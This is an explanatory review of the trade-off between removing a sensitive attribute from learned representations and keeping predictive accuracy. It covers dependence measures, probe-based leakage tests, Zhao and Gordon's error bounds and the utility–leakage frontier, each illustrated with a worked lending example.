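# The cost of removing a sensitive attribute from learned representations: predictive accuracy and reconstruction quality

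## What an invariant representation is and how its cost is measured

An invariant representation is an encoded version of data that carries no information about a chosen attribute of the people or things the data describe. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each input X into a representation Z, which later models use in place of X. Z is invariant to a sensitive attribute A, such as sex or race, if it is statistically independent of A, so seeing Z does not help anyone guess A. Removing A usually makes predictions from Z less accurate or a decoder's reconstruction of X from Z less faithful.

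Suppose a lender holds files on past loan applicants. Each file X lists details such as income, occupation, postal code and account balances. The target Y is whether the applicant repaid, and A is the applicant's race, coded 0 or 1 for two groups. The lender wants to share the files with outside firms, such as an insurer or a credit-scoring company, without letting them sort applicants by race, so it runs each file through an encoder and shares only the output, Z. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed nearly the same arrangement, in which an impartial party builds the encoder and vendors build whatever classifiers they like on its output. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, considered third parties whose objectives the encoder's builder does not know.

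Utility and leakage describe the result. Utility is how accurately Z predicts Y or how faithfully it reconstructs X, depending on the lender's purpose. Leakage is how much information about A remains in Z.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

The simplest solution is to delete the race column and share the rest. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and it fails because other columns are correlated with the deleted one. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example, the correlation between ZIP code and ethnicity in the United States. Photographs have the same problem. Blurring the faces leaves the clothes visible, and ties and dresses are strong clues to gender (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, 2024). *iFair* (2018) tested this directly on five datasets. With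 the protected column masked, a plain logistic regression still predicted group membership from the remaining columns fairly well.

Independence of Z from A is a much stronger condition. Suppose the lender's encoder gives each applicant one of three codes, and that in both groups 50% of applicants get the first code, 30% the second and 20% the third. An insurer that accepts the first two codes accepts 80% of each group. Any other rule also gives equal rates, even one that accepts each code with some probability, because a group's acceptance rate is an average over the codes and the weights are the same for both groups:

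P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ_z P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) · P(Z = z | A = a)

Here Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. Under independence the last factor does not depend on a, so neither does the left-hand side. Equality of these rates is called demographic parity, and the difference between them is the demographic parity gap. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) derives the same guarantee from the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on Z can add information about A. The guarantee extends to tasks not foreseen when Z was learned. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves that even when independence is only approximate, the mutual information between Z and A (defined below) bounds the parity gap of any decision algorithm. But these guarantees hold only for a firm that sees nothing except Z, because other data, such as a list of addresses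 bought by an insurer, can reintroduce proxies for A.

Demographic parity is contested, partly because its definition does not involve Y. Suppose 90% of one group repays and 70% of the other. A classifier that predicted repayment perfectly would have a parity gap equal to this 20-point difference in base rates, so any classifier that satisfies parity must make errors. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, which the perfect classifier would satisfy. The matching condition on the representation is that Z is independent of A among applicants with the same Y, which allows Z to contain whatever information about race repayment itself provides.

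### The training objective

Most methods train the encoder on a sum of two terms:

minimise L(Z) + λ · D(Z, A)

L is the utility loss, either the error in predicting Y or the error in rebuilding X. D measures the dependence between Z and A and is zero when they are independent. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty on dependence. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and a larger λ reduces dependence but increases the utility loss. In the extreme case, Z is the same vector for every applicant and carries no information about A, X or Y. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, use three weighted terms, one each for reconstruction, dependence and prediction. They drop the prediction term when there is no prediction task, as when removing text from photographs, and suggest dropping the reconstruction term when nobody will reuse Z for anything else.

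Values of λ can't be compared directly across papers, because papers weight the terms differently and their measures D have different scales. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) weights the two terms by 1 − λ and λ, with λ below 1, while Zemel and colleagues tried weights up to 10 on their parity term. A fair comparison evaluates both methods at the same level of leakage.

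The second common form puts a cap on leakage:

minimise L(Z) subject to D(Z, A) ≤ ε

Every solution of the penalty form also solves the cap form for some ε, as Sadeghi and colleagues note, but the converse can fail, although writers often treat the two forms as interchangeable. If the penalty form yields an encoder with leakage ε*, no encoder that leaks ε* or less can have a lower loss, because its sum would then be lower too. The encoder therefore solves the cap form with ε = ε*. To see how the converse can fail, suppose there are only three possible encoders, the first with leakage 0 and loss 10, the second with leakage 0.6 and loss 8, and the third with leakage 1 and loss 2. A cap of 0.6 selects the second, but no λ does, because the third has the lowest sum for λ below 8 and the first for λ above 8.

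The frontier is the set of best attainable pairs of utility and leakage. Varying ε traces the whole frontier, but varying λ can skip parts where utility is not a concave function of leakage.

### Bits and kernels

The most general measure of dependence comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that a second variable brings. Suppose a friend watches the fair coin and reports the result, truthfully nine times in ten. After the report the remaining uncertainty is that of a 90/10 coin, so the report carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A friend who is right 60% of the time supplies only 0.03 bits, and one who answers at random supplies none. For a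 discrete Z the formula is

I(Z; A) = Σ P(z, a) · log₂ [ P(z, a) / (P(z) P(a)) ]

which is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. *Privacy for Fairness* (2024) puts both sides of the trade in this currency, with utility as the information Z holds about the target and leakage as the information Z holds about A.

It is hard to compute. Z is usually a vector of dozens or hundreds of continuous numbers, and Sadeghi and colleagues call the calculation intractable for such vectors. Many methods therefore use kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two points are.

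Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between two groups' averages of a function of Z, over a fixed family of smooth functions. In practice, a kernel measures the similarity of pairs of points, and the squared MMD is the average similarity of pairs within the first group, plus the same for the second, minus twice the average similarity of pairs with one point from each group. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues showed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) that with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD is also zero for distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails.

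The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, measures dependence between two variables, so it also handles an A with many values, such as age. Roughly, it measures whether applicants with similar Z also tend to have similar A. With suitable kernels, it too is zero only when Z and A are independent. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues tried it on variables that were dependent but uncorrelated. Classical correlation tests cannot detect such dependence, but HSIC detected it reliably when the sample was large enough and the dependence was not too weak.

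### Reading the figures

Papers report utility and leakage in several units.

| Measure | What it applies to | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Utility, when Y is a class | Share of correct predictions, against the share of the commonest class |
| Cross-entropy | Utility, when Y is a class | Average of −log of the probability given to the true class; lower is better |
| Squared error | Utility, when Y is a number or the aim is to rebuild X | Average squared distance between truth and output; lower is better |
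| Explained variance | Utility or leakage, for numbers | 0 means no better than guessing the mean, 1 means perfect |
| Probe accuracy | Leakage, when A is a class | Accuracy above chance shows leakage |
| Mutual information | Either | In bits; zero only under independence |
| MMD, HSIC | Leakage | Zero only under independence, with a suitable kernel; the scale depends on the kernel |
| Demographic parity gap | Fairness of one classifier | Difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions |

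The cost of invariance is the utility of an unconstrained encoder minus that of a constrained one, and its apparent size depends on the baseline. If 80% of loan applicants repay, a lender who approves everyone is right 80% of the time. A fall in accuracy from 85% to 82% therefore removes three of the five percentage points gained by using the applicants' data. Cross-entropy can reflect damage that accuracy misses, because it also rises when a classifier becomes less confident in predictions that stay correct. In bits, the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach from the representation Z is the entropy of the label Y minus I(Z; Y).

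Some papers combine accuracy and the parity gap into one score. Zemel and colleagues selected models by accuracy minus the gap, and Edwards and Storkey multiplied the gap by a factor t that they varied from 0 to 3. The value of t sets how heavily parity counts relative to accuracy, so which encoder scores best depends on t.

Leakage figures are less trustworthy. Leakage is usually measured with a probe, a classifier trained to predict A from Z after the representation has been learned. A good probe score proves that Z leaks, but Z may still leak when the score is poor. For example, a linear probe can only separate groups with a flat boundary, so it cannot separate two groups when one group's vectors lie in a ring around the other's, even though the groups are perfectly separable.

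Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, measured how large the error can be. Their method sorts the dimensions of an embedding into a part for the classifier and a part that absorbs the sensitive information. They trained it to predict wavy hair, with gender as A, on photographs of celebrities encoded by CLIP, a pretrained image model. A linear probe recovered gender from the classifier's part with 64.4% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, while a small neural network reached 94.8% from the same vectors. On Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting income from census records, the method lowered the linear probe's score from 71.7% to 60.5% and the neural probe's from 79.1% to 78.5%. It had therefore removed about half of the leakage as measured by the linear probe, but almost none as measured by the neural probe. Shkabrii and colleagues do not claim full removal, since the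 method reduces linear dependence and their guarantee concerns linear classifiers.

Cerrato and colleagues used an even stronger probe. They tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of model and their settings, to predict A from each encoding. For several methods, these predictions stayed well above chance at many or all constraint strengths. One of these methods had produced fair decisions on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants, even though its encodings still contained A. The parity gap of a single classifier is therefore also a weak test of invariance. One reason they suggest is that when A and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y badly will look relatively fair.

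A weak probe can also make the loss of accuracy from removing an attribute look too small, because an encoder that seems invariant may have kept most of its accuracy by removing little of the attribute. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of the vectors that language models produce from patients' records, therefore reports a neural probe for race as well as a linear one. It balances the five racial categories so that chance accuracy is exactly 20%, and measures leakage as the deviation from that figure.

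### From prototypes to pretrained embeddings

Zemel and colleagues started this line of work in 2013. Their encoder represents each person by their probabilities of belonging to each of K prototypes, which are learned points in the input space. The training loss has three terms: the difference between the groups' average membership in each prototype, the squared error in rebuilding X, and the error in predicting Y. They tested the method with age as A on 1,000 German bank customers and 147,473 patients, and with gender as A on Adult. In one trial, they reused an encoder trained to predict income to predict a different target. Compared with predicting that target directly from X, this reduced accuracy by less than 7% and the parity gap by more than 97%.

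Matching average memberships makes a single randomly drawn prototype independent of A, but a vendor who receives the whole list of probabilities may still be able to infer A. Suppose there are two prototypes, everyone in one group has the list (0.5, 0.5), and the other group splits evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The averages agree, but each person's list still identifies their group. The linear probe that Zemel and colleagues used to check for leakage would not detect this. The automated search later recovered the attribute from their method's representations, among others.

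Two neural methods followed in 2015. Edwards and Storkey trained the encoder against an adversary, a second network that learns to predict A from Z. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, built an autoencoder that receives A separately, so Z does not need to encode it, and added an MMD penalty to reduce any remaining dependence between Z and A. Edwards and Storkey wrote at the time that it was unclear when to prefer one approach over the other. Like any probe, an adversary can miss information about A, and *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) notes that a stronger adversary may find what a weak one missed during training.

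All of these methods train the encoder with the constraint in place. That became less practical once people began using representations from large pretrained models that they could not afford to retrain. The survey by Dehdashtian and colleagues lists several attempts to remove gender, race or image background from the output of CLIP. This approach, generally called concept erasure, leaves the encoder unchanged and edits the vectors it produces. Editing can delete or rearrange information already in the vectors, but it cannot extract from X a substitute feature that predicts Y without revealing A.

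## The accuracy that must be lost under full independence

Demographic parity forces a classifier to make errors whenever base rates differ between groups, as in the earlier example with repayment rates of 90% and 70%. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on how many. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates of the two groups, meaning the shares with Y = 1, and let e₀ and e₁ be a classifier's error rates in those groups. Under demographic parity,

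e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The right-hand side of the bound is the base-rate gap. The bound applies to every classifier that uses only a fully invariant Z, since all such classifiers satisfy demographic parity.

Suppose that in the lender's files 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 repaid, and that the groups are equally large. The two groups' error rates then sum to at least the 20-point gap, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The overall error rate is the average of the two because the groups are equal in size, so it is also at least 10%. These bounds hold even if an unconstrained classifier could predict every repayment perfectly from X.

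### The proof, and why the bound is tight

If a classifier approves 40% of group 0, where only 30% repaid, then at least 10% of the group are people it approved who did not repay. In general, a classifier that approves a share q of a group with base rate p has an error rate of at least |p − q| in that group. This follows from |E[Y] − E[Ŷ]| ≤ E|Y − Ŷ|, with expectations taken within the group. The right-hand side is the error rate because Y and Ŷ are both 0 or 1.

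Parity forces q to be the same in both groups. The triangle inequality then finishes the proof, since the distance from p₀ to p₁ can't be longer than the route through q:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁

Any q between the two base rates turns the first inequality into an equality. A q outside that range wastes accuracy in both groups.

| Share approved in each group | Lowest error rate, group 0 | Lowest error rate, group 1 | Sum |
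|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 40 points |

The lender can reach these error rates if X reveals both Y and A. To approve 30% of each group, it approves every repayer in group 0 and a random three-fifths of the repayers in group 1. Its only errors are the repayers it rejects, who make up 20% of group 1. The decision is a one-bit representation that is independent of A, so a fully invariant Z can attain the bound.

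Zhao and Gordon used the extreme case Y = A to show that the bound is tight. The gap is then 100 points, and a classifier that approves everyone is right about all of one group and wrong about all of the other. In the journal version, which has the same title, Zhao and Gordon (2022) used the best unconstrained classifiers to construct a randomized classifier that is fair and as accurate as parity allows. Many fair classifiers do far worse than the bound. For example, approving everyone in the lender's files satisfies parity but gives error rates of 70% and 50%.

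### Unequal groups

The bound gives the two groups' error rates equal weight. Overall error weights them by group size, so a classifier can keep it low by putting all its errors in the smaller group. Suppose group 0 makes up 90% of applicants and group 1 makes up 10%. If the lender approves 30% of each group, group 0 has no errors, group 1 has an error rate of 20%, and overall error is only 2%. Approving 40% of each group would give both groups an error rate of 10%, so overall error would also be 10%. A lender who minimises overall error therefore approves 30% of each group, and rejects two in five of the group 1 applicants who would have repaid.

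In general, overall error cannot fall below the smaller group's share of the population times the base-rate gap. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, makes the same point about numerical predictions and proposes minimising the balanced error rate, the unweighted average of the two groups' error rates. This removes the incentive to concentrate errors in the smaller group, but it does not favour an even split, because error rates of 0% and 20% have the same average as 10% and 10%.

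### The same loss in bits

An error rate describes a single classifier, while a representation may serve many. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, worked out how much information about Y a fully invariant Z can hold. If Y and A are binary and X determines both, the maximum is

max I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − |p₀ − p₁| · H(A)

where H is entropy. In the lender's files, with equal groups, 40% of all applicants repaid, so H(Y) is 0.971 bits. H(A) is 1 bit. At most 0.971 − 0.2 = 0.771 bits survive. Put another way, the cross-entropy of any classifier that uses Z is at least 0.2 bits per applicant, whereas an unconstrained classifier could bring it to zero.

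An encoder can reach this maximum by coupling the two groups, which means pairing each part of one group with an equally large part of the other. The encoder lines up each group with its repayers first, in random order, followed by its non-repayers. It then cuts both lines at the 30% and 50% marks and gives each of the three pairs of matching segments its own code.

| Code | Share of each group | Group 0 | Group 1 |
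|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Repaid | Repaid |
| 2 | 20% | Did not repay | Repaid |
| 3 | 50% | Did not repay | Did not repay |

Each code is equally common in both groups, so the code is independent of A. Repayment can be predicted exactly from codes 1 and 3. Among applicants with code 2, everyone in group 1 repaid and no one in group 0 did, so predicting repayment is equivalent to predicting A. Since the code carries no information about A, the full 1 bit of uncertainty remains. A fifth of applicants have code 2, so the average loss is 0.2 bits. The same codes attain the bound on error rates. If a firm approves only applicants with code 1, all its errors are in group 1. If it also approves those with code 2, all its errors are in group 0.

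The proof that no encoder does better uses the same pairing. For any representation Z that is independent of A, the repayment label Y can be written as a function of Z, A and a random number S, where S is independent of Z and A together and settles whatever they leave uncertain. Each pair of values of Z and S then has two labels, one for a member of group 0 and one for a member of group 1. The pairs have the same distribution in both groups, so the first label is positive for 30% of pairs and the second for 50%. The label must therefore be negative in group 0 and positive in group 1 for at least 20% of pairs. For those pairs Y equals A, and Z and S carry no information about A, so the uncertainty about Y given Z and S is at least 0.2 · H(A). Knowing only Z cannot leave less uncertainty than knowing both, so the same bound holds for Z alone.

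The factor H(A) makes the loss largest when the groups are balanced. With a 90/10 split, H(A) falls to 0.469 bits and the loss to 0.094 bits. Someone who reads code 2 and guesses that the applicant did not repay is now right nine times in ten. The wrong guesses are all about group 1, as with the overall error rate.

### Numerical targets

For a target that is a number, Zhao and colleagues measure utility by explained variance. They require that the best estimate of A from Z, E[A | Z], is the same for every value of Z. For a binary A this is equivalent to independence. For a continuous A such as age it is weaker, because Z could still reveal how widely ages vary. Under this condition,

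Var E[Y | Z] ≤ (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between Y and A. At least a share ρ² of the target's variance is lost, which is also the share that a linear regression of Y on A would explain. A correlation of 0.5 costs at least a quarter of the variance.

The geometric proof assumes that Y and A are both linear functions of some (possibly infinite) set of features of X. They can then be treated as vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. A representation that doesn't help estimate A retains no variation in A's direction, so it can preserve at most the component of Y perpendicular to A, whose squared length is (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y).

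When the features are Gaussian, an encoder can attain this limit by outputting the residual Z = Y − bA, where b is the slope of the regression of Y on A. This residual is uncorrelated with A, which implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables.

For other distributions, the true loss can be much larger. In the lender's files, for example, repayment can be coded as 0 or 1, again with equal groups. Its variance is 0.24 and its correlation with A is about 0.2, so the formula gives a loss of at least 0.01 in squared error. Using the three codes loses 0.05, because a fifth of applicants have code 2, where the best estimate is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The pairing argument, with variance in place of entropy, proves that 0.05 is the minimum, which is five times the bound based on correlation.

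Comparing whole distributions is more precise. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of numbers is based on pairing values of equal rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. W₁ is the average absolute difference between paired values, and W₂ is the square root of the average squared difference. Zhao proved that for any predictor satisfying parity, the two groups' mean absolute errors sum to at least the W₁ distance between their distributions of Y. The same holds for root-mean-square errors and W₂. The proof repeats the triangle argument with Wasserstein distance in place of the difference in rates.

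Suppose the lender wants to predict what share of a loan each applicant will repay, and the two groups' distributions have the same shape but average 30% and 50%. Both distances are 20 points, so the groups' mean absolute errors sum to at least 20 points. Independence can force errors even when the averages are equal. If everyone in group 0 repays 40%, while half of group 1 repays 20% and the other half 60%, W₁ is again 20 points.

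For squared error there is an exact formula when the predictor may use A. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) linked the best fair predictor to a barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. According to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), the extra error equals the average squared W₂ distance from the groups' distributions to this barycenter, provided the distributions have densities. For two groups, an identity in Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, reduces this to

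extra squared error = w₀ · w₁ · W₂²

Here w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the population, and W₂ is the distance between the distributions of the best unconstrained predictions in the two groups. The best fair predictor finds each applicant's rank within their own group and returns the weighted average of the two groups' predictions at that rank. Its output is independent of A and could serve as Z, so the formula also gives the minimum loss of accuracy for a fully invariant representation whose encoder takes A as input.

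Suppose the best predictions, like the repaid shares, differ between the groups by 20 points at every rank. If the groups are of equal size, every prediction moves by 10 points and the extra squared error is 0.25 · 0.2² = 0.01. With a 90/10 split, the extra error falls to 0.0036, but predictions move by 2 points for the large group and 18 for the small one. If the groups are of equal size and the yes-or-no label is predicted perfectly, the predictions differ by 1 at a fifth of the ranks. W₂² is then 0.2 and the extra squared error is 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05, the same as with the three codes.

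Zhao notes that parity reduces accuracy more for a predictor that has A as an input than for one that does not. Access to A improves the unconstrained predictor, but under parity the two kinds of predictor are equally accurate.

### Noisy labels

The proof of the error bound never uses the assumption that X determines Y, so the error rates sum to at least the base-rate gap even with noisy labels. But with noisy labels, some of those errors would occur without any constraint, and the cost of invariance is only the increase in error. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) exactly characterizes the minimum error under parity for classifiers that may use A. In the binary case, a classifier reaches this minimum by ranking the members of each group by their probability of a positive label and approving the same top share of each group, with the share chosen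 to produce the fewest errors. Two of the paper's examples show that the base-rate gap no longer determines the cost with noisy labels.

In one example, everyone in the first group has a positive label, and the labels in the second group are coin flips that X does not help to predict. The gap between the groups' rates of positive labels is 50 points. A classifier that predicts positive for everyone satisfies parity and has error rates of 0% and 50%, which sum to exactly the gap, consistent with the theorem. Parity does not reduce accuracy here, because no classifier does better even without that constraint.

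In the other example, the two groups are the same size and a third of each has a positive label, so the gap is zero. X determines the label in the first group and is useless in the second. The best unconstrained classifier makes no errors on the first group and predicts negative for everyone in the second, which breaks parity. Its overall error is 16.7%. The best fair classifier labels a third of each group positive, choosing at random in the second group, and has an overall error of 22.2%.

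In the coin-flip example, parity doesn't reduce accuracy because accuracy is measured by counting errors. Under squared error, the best predictions for each group average to that group's base rate, so W₂, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions of best predictions, is at least the gap between their base rates. Parity therefore increases the squared error by at least w₀ · w₁ times the squared gap, where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the population, however noisy the labels are.

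Cross-entropy also rises in the coin-flip example. Without a constraint, it averages 0.5 bits over two equal groups. X predicts Y only through group membership, so an invariant representation can carry no information about Y. The best prediction is then a 75% chance for everyone, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.81 bits. The increase is 0.31 bits, less than the product of the gap and H(A), which is 0.5 bits. Zhao, Dan and colleagues state in a footnote that this product is an additional loss even when labels are noisy. The example contradicts that, although the product is still a valid lower bound on total cross-entropy.

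Among the regression bounds, the ρ² result still holds if Y and A are replaced by their best predictions from X. Zhao's version of the Wasserstein bound for noisy data subtracts twice the sum of the two groups' unavoidable errors, so with enough noise it becomes negative and uninformative.

Noise matters a great deal on real data. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult census dataset, with gender as A and an income of at least $50,000 as the positive label. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 points. They added an adversary on the network's last hidden layer and varied the adversary's weight.

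| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

At weight 5 the network came close to parity, and the summed error had risen by only 2 points, about a tenth of the base-rate gap. Zhao and Gordon regard the results as consistent with their theory, and error did rise with the weight. But the summed error was already above 19.7 points before they added any constraint, so the experiment provides little evidence about the size of the bound. The bound also cannot explain the last step, where the summed error rose by 6.5 points while the parity gap barely changed.

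The information formula also gives a loose bound on Adult. Zhao, Dan and colleagues estimated that a fully invariant representation could keep at most 0.628 bits of information about income, but a network trained without any constraint kept only 0.216 bits. The estimate assumes that census records determine income, which they do not.

### More groups, more classes and finite samples

With more than two groups, the lender still looks for the single approval rate that causes the fewest errors. If three equally large groups have base rates of 30%, 50% and 70% and labels are noiseless, the best common rate is 50%. The error rates are then 20%, 0% and 20%, or 13.3% overall. When there are also more than two classes, a shared distribution over the classes replaces the approval rate. Zhao and Gordon's journal version reports that the bound has no closed formula for more than two groups, but that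 a linear program computes it efficiently.

All of these limits concern the whole population, but a lender can only estimate base rates from a sample. For regression, Zhao gives a version that takes the distance between the groups' targets in a sample of n people and subtracts a correction proportional to 1/√n. The user chooses the probability with which this bound holds, and a higher probability requires a larger correction. With a small sample, the correction can exceed the measured distance, which makes the bound uninformative.

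## How the cost grows as the constraint is tightened

A lender may accept a little leakage if that preserves most of the accuracy. Whether it does depends on the shape of the frontier between utility and leakage. For numerical targets, this frontier has an exact formula. Under it, the first cuts in leakage barely reduce utility, but removing the last one percent can reduce it more than all the earlier cuts combined.

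### The plane of utility and leakage

The information plane, as Zhao and colleagues call it, plots each encoder's utility I(Z; Y) on the horizontal axis and its leakage I(Z; A) on the vertical axis. An encoder that gives every applicant the same code is at the bottom left, and one that passes X on unchanged is at the top right. An ideal encoder would be at the bottom right, keeping all the information about Y and none about A, but no encoder can reach that corner if Y and A are dependent. The frontier is the lower-right edge of the attainable region.

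One end of the frontier is full invariance. In the lender's files, where the groups are equally large, 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 repaid, and X determines both Y and A, utility at that end is 0.771 bits. The other end is full utility with the least possible leakage. If Z determines Y, it contains at least as much information about A as Y does, so the minimum leakage is I(A; Y), which the encoder Z = Y attains. In the lender's files this minimum is only 0.030 bits, but removing it reduces utility by 0.2 bits.

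The lender can reach any point on the straight line between the two ends by tossing a biased coin for each applicant to choose one of the two encoders. It sends the result of the toss along with the code. The toss is independent of Y and A, so utility and leakage are both weighted averages of the two encoders' values. This works for any two encoders, so the attainable region is convex. Zhao and colleagues prove the same for explained variance. Because the region is convex, each cut in leakage lowers utility by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

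For classification, Zhao and colleagues show only that the region includes this straight line. The true frontier can be better, as it is in the lender's files. The fully invariant encoder gave code 2 to 20% of each group, mixing non-repayers from group 0 with repayers from group 1. If the lender shrinks code 2 to 10% of each group and moves the applicants it removes to the code that matches their repayment, code 1 covers 30% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and code 3 covers 60% and 50%. This halves the loss of utility to 0.1 bits and leaks 0.0085 bits. Choosing between the two end points by a fair coin toss gives the same utility but leaks 0.015 bits.

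### The exact curve for numerical targets

For numerical targets, Zhao and colleagues measure utility as the share of Y's variance that Z explains, and leakage as the share α of A's variance that Z explains. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and A, taken as positive. For α between 0 and ρ², the share of Y's variance kept is at most

1 − ρ² − α + 2αρ² + 2ρ · √((1 − ρ²) · α · (1 − α))

This is the same as

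cos²(arcsin ρ − arcsin √α)

As a check, the cosine of the difference expands to √(1 − ρ²) · √(1 − α) + ρ√α, and squaring that sum gives the first formula.

The second version has a geometric meaning. As in the proof of the ρ² bound, Y and A are vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. If ρ = 0.5, that angle is 60°, so Y lies 30° from the nearest direction perpendicular to A. A fully invariant encoder has to use that direction, and it keeps cos² 30° = 75% of Y's variance. An encoder that tilts 15° from there towards Y keeps cos² 15° = 93% of Y's variance, but it also explains sin² 15° = 6.7% of A's.

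| Share of A's variance explained (α) | Correlation with A (√α) | Share of Y's variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 83% |
| 0% | 0 | 75% |

The explained variance in Y falls by 4 percentage points when leakage drops from 25% to 10%, and by 8 points when leakage drops from 1% to zero. The first reductions have less effect because the squared cosine is flat near its maximum, so tilting the representation slightly away from Y loses almost no explained variance.

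The steepness near zero leakage depends partly on the choice of scale. Utility there rises in proportion to √α, so the curve is vertical at α = 0. If the lender measures leakage by the correlation √α instead, the slope at zero is finite. Reducing the correlation from 0.5 to zero in successive steps of 0.1 lowers utility by 1.3, 3.5, 5.3, 6.9 and 8.1 points. The last step still causes the largest loss, but the losses grow gradually. With mutual information, the curve is also vertical at zero, at least for Gaussian variables, because mutual information is nearly proportional to α when leakage is small.

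Zhao and colleagues prove that encoders can reach every point on the curve when the features of X are Gaussian. If Y and A both have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the fully invariant encoder is Z = Y − 0.5A. Subtracting half as much gives Z = Y − 0.25A, which is also on the curve and explains 7.7% of the variance of A and 94% of the variance of Y. For other distributions, the curve is an upper limit that encoders may not reach.

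### Error rates under approximate parity

The bound on error rates falls in a straight line. Its proof went from one group's base rate to the other's through a shared approval rate. If the two approval rates may differ, the route has a third leg, as long as the demographic parity gap. Zhao and Gordon therefore obtain

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − parity gap

Each point of parity gap that the lender allows lowers the bound on the sum of the groups' error rates by one point, so closing the last five points of the gap raises the bound by as much as closing the first five. If the lender approves 30% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, the error rates are 0% and 15%, which sum to the 20-point base-rate gap minus the 5-point parity gap.

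The same decisions look quite different when leakage is measured in bits, because the information a decision carries about A grows roughly with the square of the parity gap. Approving 30% of group 0 and 41% of group 1 leaks just under 0.01 bits, about a third of what a perfect prediction of repayment leaks. Yet it reduces the summed error from 20 points to 9, recovering more than half of the loss.

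A parity gap describes one classifier, so to cover every classifier that uses Z, Zhao and Gordon replace it with the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This distance is the largest parity gap that any rule based on Z can produce. When the groups are the same size, the best possible probe has an accuracy of 50% plus half this distance. If that probe reaches 55%, the distance is 10 points and the summed error in the lender's files is at least 10 points. A real probe may be less accurate than the best possible one, so using its accuracy in the formula can overstate the bound.

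Zhao and Gordon also give two versions of the form

e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ · (d(Y) − d(Z))²

where d(Y) is the distance between the groups' distributions of labels and d(Z) the distance between their distributions of representations. The bounds require that d(Z) is no larger than d(Y). One version uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The other uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, whose square equals I(Z; A) when the groups are equally large, so it links error directly to leakage in bits. Both are weak. At full independence they give lower bounds of 1.1 and 1.5 points for the lender's files, where the true minimum is 20. At a leakage of 0.01 bits the Jensen-Shannon bound is below 0.3 points.

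### Caps on leakage in bits

Two papers from 2025 put a cap on leakage and ask how much utility it allows. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, require I(Z; A) ≤ ε. They add a cap on compression, I(Z; X) ≤ r, which limits how much of the input Z may describe. Their encoder may see A and Y as well as X. They prove two ceilings on utility:

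I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | A) + ε

I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | X) + r

H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when A is known. The first upper bound, I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | A) + I(Z; A), follows from the identity I(Z; Y) = H(Y | A) + I(Z; A) − H(Y | Z, A) − I(Z; A | Y), since neither of the subtracted terms can be negative.

Each extra bit of permitted leakage raises the first ceiling by one bit. An encoder can reach this ceiling if A is a function of Y and r is large enough. In one of the paper's examples, Y is a digit from 0 to 9 and A sorts the digits into three classes. The encoder can convey, without any leakage, the information that distinguishes digits within a class. Each further bit about the digit adds one bit of leakage.

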